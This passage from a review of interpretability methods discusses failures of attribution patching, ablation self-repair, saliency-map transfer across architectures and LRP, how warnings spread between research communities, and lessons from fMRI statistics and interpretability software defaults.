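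It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better estimates. The integrated scores had a higher linear correlation with exact patching on every task, but their total error wasn't consistently lower, and the plain version ranked the full set of connections more accurately. The integrated version mainly did better at picking out the few connections that matter most.

This case qualifies as a rediscovery. The warning dates from 2017. In 2023, Syed and colleagues reported that attribution patching recovered the components of circuits that researchers had found by hand, which seemed to show that the method worked. Hanna and colleagues then confirmed the overlap but showed that a circuit can overlap heavily with the one found by hand and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour.

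Papers can also overstate the correction. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses the integrated version to edit facts in language models, says that the plain version "fails in deep non-linear networks". But Kramár and colleagues recommend the plain version for MLP neurons when a study averages over many prompts. The outputs of these neurons, measured after their nonlinear function, don't feed straight into another nonlinear function, and cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt.

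### When later layers make up for an ablation

Saturation makes a gradient a poor estimate of the effect of patching. Compensation can make even an exact patching result misleading, because the measured output includes later layers' response to the change.

*The Hydra Effect* measured how later layers compensate for an ablated layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. It separated a layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the score of the predicted word, from the total change in that score when the layer is ablated. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs that had been lowering the word's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

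Only the first response looks like one component taking over another's job. As an example of the second, suppose a head adds 10 to a word's score and a later MLP responds by subtracting 7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 3. No other component has started doing what the head did, even though the small drop makes it look as if the network has repaired most of the damage.

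People often regain some abilities in the weeks and months after a stroke, as the surviving parts of the brain adapt. A transformer compensates for damage within a single run, while its weights stay fixed, so it can't have relearned anything. In both cases, a small remaining deficit is weak evidence that the damaged part did little before. In a transformer, unlike in a brain, researchers can check this by holding every later component at its original output and measuring the direct effect alone.

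Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation after ablating single heads on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in models from several families, mostly in later layers, but its size varied widely. For the same head, it could be negligible on one word and larger than the head's whole contribution on another.

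Part of it came not from any head or MLP but from layer normalization, the same rescaling of the residual stream that can distort zero ablation. If an ablation changes the stream's length from S to S′, and no other component responds, the correct word's score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original score is 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of the expected −0.5, because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

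The rescaling compensates for an ablation only if the ablation shortens the residual stream, which it usually does when the head was supporting the correct word. Other components tend to push in the same direction, so removing the head's output makes the total shorter. Rushing and Nanda measured this for one head in Pythia-160M on the words where it contributed most. S/S′ was above 1, meaning the stream had shortened, on 91% of those words when they replaced the head's output with resampled values, 99% with means and 100% with zeros. Another head was in the last attention layer, so no later head or MLP could respond to its removal. Zeroing it sometimes raised the correct word's score even though the head had been supporting that word, so the rescaling must have been responsible.

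Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as rough, and they capped each value between 0% and 100% to keep extreme cases from dominating the average. Elsewhere, the paper describes the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

The general problem was known before *The Hydra Effect*, which cites a 2016 study by Veit and colleagues. They removed layers from ResNets and found that the remaining layers often didn't depend on them. An ablation can therefore have a small effect even if the network doesn't respond to it. Wang and colleagues had also seen backup heads, which take over when other heads are ablated, in GPT-2 small. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* found compensation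 in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

The rescaling requires a normalization step that uses the current activations. Many convolutional networks use batch normalization, which after training relies on fixed values that an ablation can't change. The rescaling doesn't require attention, so a recurrent network with layer normalization could have the same problem.

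Compensation, or self-repair, doesn't count as a rediscovery here. It may help explain why Michel and colleagues could zero most of BERT's heads one at a time with little damage. That result still stands, and self-repair contradicts only the further claim that those heads do nothing in the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda argue that compensation also does less damage to searches for circuits than it might seem, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial compensation. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

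### Saliency methods on eight kinds of network

Saliency methods can fail on a new architecture because they rely on assumptions about how the network stores or combines information. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with 13 methods on eight image classifiers, including ResNet-50, a standard vision transformer, and transformers with more efficient forms of attention.

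They ranked the methods by localization, meaning how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. If the rankings matched perfectly across networks, their average correlation would be 1. It was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, it was only 0.17. (Linear attention replaces softmax with a formula that is cheaper for large images.)

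Most of the disagreement between those two networks comes from Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++. When we recalculated the correlation from the published scores without these two, it rose from 0.17 to about 0.87, so the other nine methods keep nearly the same order on both networks. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that some methods transfer badly than that rankings in general transfer badly.

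Grad-CAM's results on five of the networks were:

| Network | Design | Peak inside the box | Share of map on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard vision transformer | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | Attention within small windows | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention, larger model | 0.55 | 0.27 |
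| Random | None | 0.61 | 0.18 |

On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's peak was inside the box less often than a random point would be. But Nishankar and colleagues warn that the boxes are large and usually central, so a method can score well with a blob near the middle of the image. They prefer the measure in the last column, which is the share of the map's total score that falls within the object's exact outline. By this measure, Grad-CAM was slightly above chance on EfficientViT-B2. Its perfect score on Swin-B was misleading, since only half of the map was on the object.

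They also warn that differences between the networks may not come from architecture alone, because the networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters. The smaller EfficientViT scored 0.70 and the larger one 0.55, although they share a design. Nishankar and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about the direction of the failure. The smaller differences may also be noisier than they look. For three of the eight networks, every box score is a multiple of 0.02, which we would expect if the scores were computed on 50 images instead of the stated 1,000.

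They say Grad-CAM failed because linear attention lets every location draw on the whole image, which makes the final feature map flatter. On 20 images, the map varied about half as much across locations in EfficientViT as in Swin. This may be part of the reason, but it can't be enough by itself, because every token in ViT-B/16 can also draw on the whole image, and Grad-CAM did almost as well there as on ResNet-50.

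Grad-CAM++ is unstable for a more specific reason. It computes its weights by dividing by a sum of higher-order derivatives that can come close to zero. In a rerun on 100 images, the researchers changed each image slightly and measured how much the map changed in proportion. On ViT-B/16, the typical change was 2.0, but the largest was 523. On another transformer with global attention, Grad-CAM++ produced no usable map for 78 of the 100 images. On Swin-B and another transformer with more limited attention, it was as stable as Grad-CAM. Dividing by a number near zero is risky on any network, but global attention seems to make it much more common.

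### Transformers that suit a convolutional method

Grad-CAM behaves on Swin, a transformer, much as it does on a convolutional network. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) argues that the important factor is which features the model uses to make its decision. Swin keeps a grid of features that corresponds to regions of the image and bases its answer on that grid, as Grad-CAM assumes. A standard vision transformer usually bases its answer on the CLS token instead.

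Jia and colleagues ran a pixel-deletion test on images of defects in semiconductor wafers, averaging the model's confidence as more pixels were removed, so lower scores are better. Attention rollout scored 0.211 on a standard vision transformer, while Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on Swin and two convolutional networks. Because the models differed as well as the methods, they also ran RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the output. RISE scored about 0.1 on every model, which suggests that the large gap between rollout and Grad-CAM came from the explanation methods.

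RISE also beat all the methods that the researchers had matched to an architecture, so a suitable method isn't necessarily the best one. The order of the models reversed when the researchers blurred the deleted pixels instead of setting them to zero, much as the choice of replacement can change the result of an ablation. The numbers therefore only weakly support a ranking, but asking what the model reads is still a useful check.

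Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had a problem that depends even more directly on the transformer's design. LRP passes the output score backwards and divides it among the inputs, and the total should stay the same at every layer. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) found that the existing rules for transformers gave no share to positional encodings, the signals that tell a transformer where each token is. Suppose one coordinate of a token's input is 3 from the word plus 1 from its position, and the coordinate's relevance is 8. The word should get 6 and the position 2. If the method reports only the word's share, the total drops from 8 to 6.

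This error is new. Researchers could not have met it in standard recurrent networks, which have no positional encodings because they read words in order. However, anyone could have noticed that the scores no longer added up.

### Checks before running a method

A practical way to classify these failures is to see how much we need to know about the network to predict them.

| Failure | What makes it possible | Old or new | Check |
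|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | A flat stretch in the function between two inputs | Old | Look for attention weights near 0 or 1 that change between prompts |
| Cancellation | Several paths with opposite effects | General, but skip connections create many such paths | Block one layer's paths at a time |
| Compensation | Later components that respond to earlier ones | General warning old, some mechanisms new | Hold later components fixed and compare |
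| Rescaling | Normalization that uses current activations | Depends on the architecture | Hold the normalization factor fixed |
| Lost positional relevance | Positional encodings | New | Check that the scores add up to the output |
| Grad-CAM on a poor target | Features that don't match image locations, or that the output doesn't read | Depends on the architecture | Trace what the output layer reads |

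The warnings about saturation, cancellation and compensation follow from how gradients and ablations work, so they are worth taking seriously even without a transformer study. Such a study is still useful for showing where a problem is worst, such as in queries and keys.

A user can often learn a lot about architecture-dependent failures from the model's code. In ViT-B/16, the output layer uses only the CLS token, so the image tokens after the last layer receive no gradient. Grad-CAM would give a blank map there, so Nishankar and colleagues had to apply it at the input to the last block. The code also shows whether the normalization factor depends on the current activations and whether the model adds positional vectors to its input.

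Some failures can't be predicted from a model's code. The code doesn't show which attention heads will compensate for a missing one, and the amount of compensation varies from word to word. Grad-CAM also fails on EfficientViT, even though the model has a 7 × 7 grid of final features, as Swin does, and so would pass an obvious check.

A small trial can catch such cases. For attribution patching, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of low-scoring components, which puts a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. For Grad-CAM, a user could compare a few dozen maps with occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the output. On EfficientViT-B2, the peak of the occlusion map fell inside the box 88% of the time. Occlusion takes about 11 seconds per image, versus 0.03 for Grad-CAM, so checking 50 images would take about nine minutes.

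## Did later researchers know of the earlier warnings?

Researchers can repeat an old mistake because they never heard of the warning, because they judged that it didn't apply, or because they cited it but skipped the check. A paper's reference list and stated limitations help distinguish these cases, but a missing citation is only weak evidence of ignorance. For example, the 2022 post that introduced causal scrubbing didn't cite closely related work by Geiger and colleagues on causal abstraction. When a reader pointed this out, the developers replied that they had known that work well and thought theirs was importantly different, but had apparently forgotten to cite it.

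### What two ablation papers cited

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the outputs of attention heads to zero in BERT and in a translation model. They cite pruning research going back to 1990, but not *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, which a year earlier had compared zero with the mean as replacement values in older networks. They don't discuss whether zero was a suitable replacement. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder made a statistically significant difference when zeroed. They worried that such results might hold only for one small test set, so they repeated the ablations on a different kind of text. The effects on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5.

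The 2018 paper might well have reassured them rather than warned them, because setting activations to zero had done less damage there than setting them to their mean. Zeroing also suited their purpose of finding heads that an engineer could delete. Deleting half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster.

Michel and colleagues did take something useful from the pruning literature. To choose which heads to delete, they scored each one by

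importance = average over inputs of |a · ∂L/∂a|,

where a is the head's output and L the model's error. They noted that this was equivalent to a pruning method from 2017. It is also what the formula for attribution patching gives, apart from the sign, if the replacement activation is zero. Nanda proposed attribution patching for language models only some years later, so the basic calculation was already available to anyone who read about pruning. Michel and colleagues had even found that taking the absolute value for each input was crucial, since positive and negative effects would otherwise cancel in the average.

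By 2022, researchers had noticed the problem with zero ablation on transformers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of name completion in GPT-2 small, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call zero an arbitrary value and point out that later components may rely on a head's average output. They report that zero ablation gave noisy results and compare their use of mean ablation to a correction in a forum post from the same year. They cite neither the 2018 paper nor Hooker and colleagues' 2019 work on deleted pixels. They seem to have learned about the problem from their own experiments and from people doing related work. Of the 23 works in their reference list, 14 date from 2021 or 2022 and only four from before 2020.

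One of those four is Jain and Wallace's 2019 criticism of attention weights, and Wang and colleagues did act on it. They found heads that put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and suspected that these heads copied whatever they attended to. To test this, they checked what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the model's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also tested the heads with interventions.

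*Interpretability in the Wild* is a mild case of citing a check without running it. It says that some heads should be examined with the more thorough analysis of weights described by Elhage and colleagues, but that there was not enough time. It also reports a failed test. If a circuit is complete, removing any part of it should have the same effect on the circuit alone as on the whole model. Random parts passed this test, but a deliberate search found parts for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, compared with the intact model's total preference of 3.56 for the right name. The introduction says that the circuit fails the hardest tests, a limitation that is lost when only the headline figure of 87% recovery is cited.

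### Probing and sparse autoencoders

Much of the evidence on probing consists of complaints from earlier probing researchers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability research on language models, collects several. In 2023 Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". The same year Yonatan Belinkov, who had published a review of the shortcomings of probes in 2022, welcomed new work by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling language models' representations, but said it failed to engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines.

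Critics also said that a 2022 paper by Burns and colleagues, which trained a classifier on activations without labelled answers, used the word "probe" but ignored the literature on probing. These complaints are better evidence of missing citations than of wrong results. To show that the omission mattered, a critic would have to run the missing baseline and find that it changed the conclusion, as Elazar and colleagues did for part of Tenney and colleagues' claim about BERT.

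That earlier case also shows that researchers can overlook a check from their own field. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues tested a probe by changing the activations it read. A year later, Tenney and colleagues drew conclusions from probes alone. Both groups belonged to the natural language processing community that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe.

SAE researchers had a better excuse, because Bricken and colleagues had run a random baseline in 2023 and the method had passed. Heap and colleagues also mention a 2024 chess study in which SAEs revealed much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Someone who knew both results could reasonably have concluded that the warning about saliency maps didn't apply to SAEs.

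But the chess result may not carry over to language. Heap and colleagues point out that rare concepts in language, such as "serendipitous", tend to be meaningful, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare. A random network that only preserves the sparse structure of its input could therefore look meaningful on text but not on chess.

The warning eventually reached SAE research through citations. Heap and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues' tests of saliency maps as their reason for comparing trained and random networks, and Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues. An early SAE paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), cites older work on sparse coding. This suggests its authors knew where the method came from, but doesn't show whether they knew how related methods had failed.

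### Two research communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of these omissions have a social cause. Language processing researchers began publishing detailed analyses of recurrent networks around 2016 and had their own workshop by 2018. Chris Olah used the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, at first for work on images, and a separate community formed around it. Many of its later members joined because they were worried about the dangers of advanced AI, and came from outside language processing or even outside machine learning.

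This second community moved to language models in 2021 without much contact with the first. Until mid-2023 it shared most of its findings on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and some members opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Popular guides for newcomers often covered the literature only from 2021 or 2022 onward. Many language-processing researchers, in turn, didn't know that this community existed.

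One popular guide attributed activation patching to a 2022 paper, although Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had each applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Researchers were less likely to be unaware of the warnings about saliency maps. Olah has said that the term "mechanistic interpretability" was meant to separate the study of circuits from saliency methods, which were facing growing criticism. The community therefore began partly as a response to that criticism, yet its members later returned to gradients with attribution patching, which has the same saturation problem. They may have associated the criticism with image heatmaps, and not with using gradients to estimate the effect of a change.

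Saphra and Wiegreffe's account fits much of the evidence, but it rests largely on examples and social media posts rather than a citation count. Wiegreffe also coauthored the 2019 reply about attention weights, so the account comes from the side whose work others overlooked. The split between the two communities doesn't explain Michel and colleagues' reference list, because they worked in language processing and published before the second community had a name. Their omission more likely reflects the older gap between research on language and research on images.

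### Is a new name a problem?

In 2023, critics within AI safety said that their own community had renamed old problems and then worked on them in isolation. Their main examples were "polysemanticity", where one neuron responds to several unrelated things, and "superposition", where a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Other researchers had studied much the same problem as "entanglement" since 2012, and a 2016 paper had used "superposition" for embeddings of words with several meanings. People who search only for the new terms will miss methods published under "entanglement". The critics also said that senior researchers often told newcomers to start a project instead of reading widely.

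The replies objected that different groups often use different names for one idea, and that the names can emphasize different aspects of it. They also argued that finding a precursor proves little, because a reader with hindsight can find one for nearly any paper, and that rediscovering a result can teach people more than reading about it. One reply said the charge would be more convincing with a specific example of a paper that claimed an old result as new, or of a confusion that reading earlier work would have prevented.

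That last demand is fair, and the argument about names doesn't fully meet it. Two papers can discuss the same broad problem and still report different experiments. The critics answered that they objected less to missing citations than to years of redundant work, but it is hard to measure how much work people would have avoided by reading more. Cases like attribution patching are easier to judge because the error is documented and both the warning and the correction are dated.

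### Warnings that were easy to find

Some published warnings were general and addressed to interpretability researchers. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt argued that these researchers relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, stated hypotheses vaguely, left methods untested and measured too little. They also said that too few studies checked whether explanations helped people. They described one experiment in which saliency maps didn't help people predict a model's answers to questions about images, and another in which the maps helped only slightly.

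They also warned about ablation. Removing a neuron from a trained network shows what happens to a network that developed with that neuron, but not whether the network needed to develop it. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos had trained image networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class. The networks did about as well or better, so they apparently didn't need that selectivity. Similarly, other researchers had found that removing an LSTM neuron that closely tracked the sentiment of a text had little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment.

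Even this paper omits at least one earlier warning. Morcos and Leavitt end with an example hypothesis for others to imitate, which calls for setting activity in chosen directions to zero. It doesn't include a comparison with another replacement value. Morcos had led the 2018 study that made this comparison, so the omission can't be due to ignorance. Perhaps zero seemed safe because it had done less damage in that study, or the choice seemed too small a detail for a general paper.

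Morcos and Leavitt cited earlier pleas for rigour from 2017, 2018 and 2019, and didn't present their advice as new. A general plea that researchers need to repeat every year or so probably isn't enough by itself. Advice to test one's assumptions is easy to agree with, but it doesn't identify which assumption a particular experiment depends on.

A more favourable view is that interpretability researchers worry about their methods more than anyone else in AI. Those who hold this view contrast them with researchers in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. When reports suggested that some apparent breakthroughs in post-training came from contaminated data, researchers there carried on without declaring a crisis. This view is only an impression, but it is compatible with the complaints about missing citations, because people can worry a great deal about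 whether SAEs work without knowing about a control designed for probes in 2019.

Who gives the warning may also matter. According to the developers of a competing approach, critical studies of SAEs had little influence until prominent SAE researchers began to express doubts themselves, and then opinion shifted abruptly. This account deserves some caution because of its source. If it is right, many researchers had heard the criticism for some time and discounted it.

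### How criticism spreads in other sciences

Studies of citations in other fields give a rough idea of how often criticism reaches later readers. *Do rebuttals affect future science?* (Banobi, Branch and Hilborn, 2011) tracked citations of seven prominent articles and their rebuttals. The originals received 17 times as many citations as the rebuttals, and their yearly citations didn't fall after the rebuttals appeared. Of the papers that cited an original without mentioning a rebuttal, 95% accepted its claim. Papers that did cite a rebuttal were neutral about the original on average, though 8% misread the rebuttal as agreeing with it.

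*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) used three large projects that repeated published experiments from psychology, economics and general science journals. Findings that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated, and this gap didn't change after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of the failed findings acknowledged the failure.

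These results make it plausible that a published warning would not affect most later work, but the reason is unclear. The other 88% of citations could come from people who hadn't heard of the failure, doubted it, or cited the original for an unrelated reason. Papers that cited a rebuttal were more neutral, but this doesn't prove that rebuttals change minds, since sceptics are more likely to look for them.

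The comparison with interpretability is also loose. Both studies tracked criticism of particular findings, whereas most of the warnings about probes, ablations and saliency maps concern a method that thousands of papers might use. A closer equivalent would count how many of the papers that used zero ablation on transformers after 2018 also tried a second replacement value. Without such a count, the figures of 17 times and 12% are a reason to expect that warnings often fail to spread, but they don't measure how often this happens with transformers.

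### When repeating a check is replication

Some of this repetition was useful. Results on older networks don't always hold for transformers, so someone has to repeat the checks. The 2018 comparison favored zero over the mean, but zero is usually the worse choice on transformers. Bricken and colleagues' random baseline gave a reassuring result on a small model, and it took a repeat on larger models to show that the result could change. With saliency methods, some researchers who found flaws in old methods designed new ones, and others then found flaws in those too. Morcos and Leavitt see this as a sign of how important iteration and replication are.

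Researchers can replicate a result without knowing about the original. If two groups find the same problem independently, neither can have been influenced by the other's expectations. Geiger and colleagues developed their version of activation patching independently of Vig and colleagues, but they learned of that work before publishing and cited it, so readers could connect the two.

This defence has limits. A repeat is much more informative if researchers compare it with the original, which requires knowing about the original and reporting similar measurements. Wang and colleagues' remark that zero ablation was noisy supports the earlier concern about replacement values, but they give no figures that could be compared with the results from convolutional networks. The defence also applies only to people who run the check, not to studies that drew conclusions without it or to readers who relied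 on those conclusions until a correction appeared.

Not knowing about a warning did harm only if the researchers would have acted differently had they known. Michel and colleagues would probably have ablated with zeros anyway. For attribution patching, the 2017 work on saturation offered a remedy, integrated gradients. Using it from the start would have required a few extra gradient calculations and avoided some of the failed circuits that Hanna and colleagues later found.

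## What makes a warning travel with a method?

A warning in a paper helps only those who have read it and remember it when they use the method. It can reach more people through something they already use, such as a software default, a journal's reporting rules or a shared benchmark. Researchers have proposed all of these for interpretability, but mostly too recently for anyone to have measured their effect. The record is longer in brain imaging, where several people have counted how many papers followed the advice.

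### A dead salmon in a scanner

Functional MRI (fMRI) records a signal related to blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain called voxels. Researchers usually test each voxel separately for a difference between two conditions, such as looking at photographs and resting. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels. If a voxel counts as active whenever p < 0.001, about 130 will pass by chance even if nothing in the brain responds. Correcting for multiple comparisons means using a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests.

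*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) showed what can happen without a correction. The researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. The uncorrected analysis found active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and spinal column. Two standard corrections each left no active voxels, even when the researchers raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

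The statistics were not new, and every major software package already included a correction. Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers skipped it because they might lose their results. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had used a correction. Published papers used one more often, and later surveys mostly found higher rates of correction. The 2017 figure below comes from *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018), which also compared three earlier surveys.

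| Years of publication | Papers surveyed | Share that corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 490, from five journals | 71% |
| 2007–2012 | 241 | 59% |
| 2010–2011 | 100, from six leading journals | 81% |
| 2010–2011 | 814, from seven leading journals | 94% |
| 2017 | 388, from 125 journals | 96% |

Correction had become normal by 2017, but it's hard to say how much the salmon contributed. Surveys of overlapping years put the share of papers that corrected anywhere from 59% to 94%, so the result depends at least as much on which papers are surveyed as on the date. Leading journals may have been close to full compliance within two years of the salmon, which is fast for a field where a study can take that long to publish. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* reported that the share of uncorrected papers had fallen from between 25% and 40% to 10% by 2012, and suggested only that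 the salmon might be part of the reason.

This warning was also unusually easy to enforce, because a reviewer can check the methods section for a correction for multiple comparisons. Few warnings about interpretability can be checked with a yes-or-no question. Méloux and colleagues, who proposed testing results against many random networks, point out that the salmon study exposed an oversight with a known fix, whereas in interpretability several incompatible explanations may fit the same network.

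### When the correction itself was wrong

Most fMRI studies look for clusters instead of single voxels. They first keep the voxels that pass a lenient threshold, such as p < 0.01, and then test whether any connected group of them is larger than noise would produce. The software does this test with a formula based on an assumption about how strongly noise in nearby voxels is correlated.

Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested these formulas in *Cluster failure* (2016), using scans of people at rest. Their three million analyses treated the scans as if the people had been doing a task, so any apparent response to the task was a false positive. The software was supposed to keep the false positive rate at 5%. It did for single voxels, but for clusters the rate could reach 70%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in The Register (2016).

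*Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) explains that noise in real scans stays correlated over longer distances than the formulas assumed, and that its smoothness varies across the brain. The formulas worked well with a first threshold of 0.001 but badly with 0.01. AFNI, one of the three main packages, had also contained a bug for 15 years. A commentary from Stanford pointed out that fixing the bug didn't bring the error rate to the intended level, and that researchers had needed more than twenty years and large public datasets to discover the wider problem.

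Researchers who used these packages had followed the earlier advice and corrected their results, but they depended on whoever wrote the formula and chose the default threshold. Yeung found that 71% of cluster studies from 2017 that used SPM set a first threshold of 0.001 or stricter, compared with 38% for AFNI and 23% for FSL, whose default was 0.01. A survey of papers from 2010 and 2011 had found 20% for FSL, so the warnings published in 2014 and 2016 had hardly changed what its users did.

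This is probably the best evidence on whether warnings or defaults have more influence, though it isn't conclusive. Yeung collected the papers in July 2017, and many of the analyses must predate the 2016 paper. People who choose FSL may also differ from people who choose SPM. But the 2014 warning had been out for three years, and the simplest explanation is that most people kept the default.

Adding a better option doesn't help much if people have to opt in to it. A permutation test reshuffles the data to estimate how large clusters get by chance, so it doesn't need the faulty assumptions. Only 6 of the 270 cluster studies in Yeung's survey used one. By 2018, after AFNI's maintainers added one, all three packages supported permutation tests.

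Eklund and colleagues found that the permutation test also sometimes gave too many false positives when a study had only one group of people. In scans from Oulu, Finland, the signal near a large vein happened to line up with the pretend task in many people. The error rate became acceptable only after they cleaned the data with a classifier retrained on Oulu scans and switched to a two-sided test.

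The 2016 warning spread quickly, partly in an exaggerated form. The paper had said that its results cast doubt on some 40,000 studies. The researchers soon corrected this to "a number of fMRI studies" in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog. In 2018 they estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the most problematic setting. AFNI's maintainers called the original conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017).

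Another reply, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, objected that the formulas fail only with a lenient first threshold, and that this was already well known. The first claim is largely consistent with Eklund and colleagues' results. The second is a poor defence, because even if specialists knew, most FSL users did not.

Papers can also cite advice without following it. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* looked at 225 papers that cited an article on thresholds. Of these, 152 cited it to justify their own threshold, but only 30 used a threshold the article recommended. None of the 30 matched both the voxel size and the smoothing the recommendation assumed.

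### Who has to act?

Researchers have proposed similar ways to spread warnings about interpretability. These differ mainly in who has to do something, and how often.

| Carrier | Who must act | Closest evidence from brain imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Striking demonstration | Readers and reviewers, every time | Correction became normal, for uncertain reasons |
| Software default | Maintainers, once | Most FSL users stayed with a lenient default |
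| Optional software check | Every user | Few studies used permutation tests |
| Reporting checklist | Authors and reviewers, for every paper | Some papers still left out basic settings |
| Rules for wording claims | Authors and reviewers, for every claim | No comparable count |
| Benchmark with a known answer | Developers of methods | Scans of resting people exposed the faulty formulas |

### Checks inside interpretability software

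The Quantus library, which Anna Hedström and colleagues released in 2022, collects more than 30 measures for evaluating saliency maps. One is the model randomization test, which users can run without programming it themselves. The library also prints a notice that the result may depend on settings such as the similarity measure, though users can turn the notice off. But Quantus reaches only people who have already decided to evaluate their maps, so someone who draws a map with other software won't see the notice.

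Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, puts a check closer to the method itself. The library is for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its default form of activation patching uses activations from another answer instead of zeros. It also offers a version of patching that tests whether the patched activation is unusual, based on Grant and colleagues' warning. The library first computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of a component's activations on ordinary inputs. It then measures how far the patched activation a is from them:

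D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the activations normally vary in each direction. For a single number, D = 2 means two standard deviations from the mean. For several numbers, D also accounts for their correlations. If two coordinates have means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, 1) has a D of about 1.0. The point (1, −1) has a D of about 4.5 because the coordinates rarely have opposite signs, even though each value is ordinary by itself.

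The library flags an activation if D is above 2. It labels the divergence "harmless" if the patch changes the score by less than 10% of the original difference between the two answers, and "pernicious" otherwise. It also reports a reliability score, which is 1 minus the share of components with pernicious divergence, and warns the user if that reliability score is below 0.7.

The fixed cutoff of 2 is a serious problem because, for normally distributed data, the average of D² equals the number of dimensions. With one dimension, about 5% of ordinary activations exceed the cutoff, and with two dimensions about 14% do. The models in Nadaf's experiments have 4,096 dimensions, so an ordinary activation would have a D of about 64. If the library estimates Σ well, it should flag nearly every activation. Estimating Σ well is also hard, because the estimated matrix has no inverse with fewer than about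 4,000 recorded activations.

If the library flags every activation, it would label every patch with a large effect as pernicious, even if the activation was normal. The reliability score would then depend only on how many components have large effects. With 64 components, a model in which 6 have large effects would score 0.91, and one in which 25 do would score 0.61 and trigger the warning. A better cutoff would come from the data, for example the value of D that 95% of ordinary activations stay below on inputs not used to estimate Σ.

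Even with a better cutoff, a patch labelled harmless could have effects that don't show up in the reward, and a parasite feature can produce a patched activation that looks normal. Nadaf fairly describes the check as a partial mitigation. Users may treat the cutoff of 2 as an established standard because it is the default, as FSL users did with 0.01.

A simpler and probably more useful feature of the library is that it stores estimated contributions and patching effects as different types of result but in the same format, so a user can plot one against the other with a single line of code. Nadaf made this comparison on three pairs of answers for each of two reward models. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. On one pair, the largest estimated contributions came from the last three MLPs, whereas patching had its largest effects in the first layers.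 Three pairs are too few to generalize about either model, but the results show that the two measurements can disagree badly.

### What a checklist can record

A reporting checklist doesn't require new experiments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, from July 2026, proposes ten items for papers that use saliency scores. It argues that every method depends on hidden choices, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and what reference input the method compares against. These choices matter because methods often disagree. The paper cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

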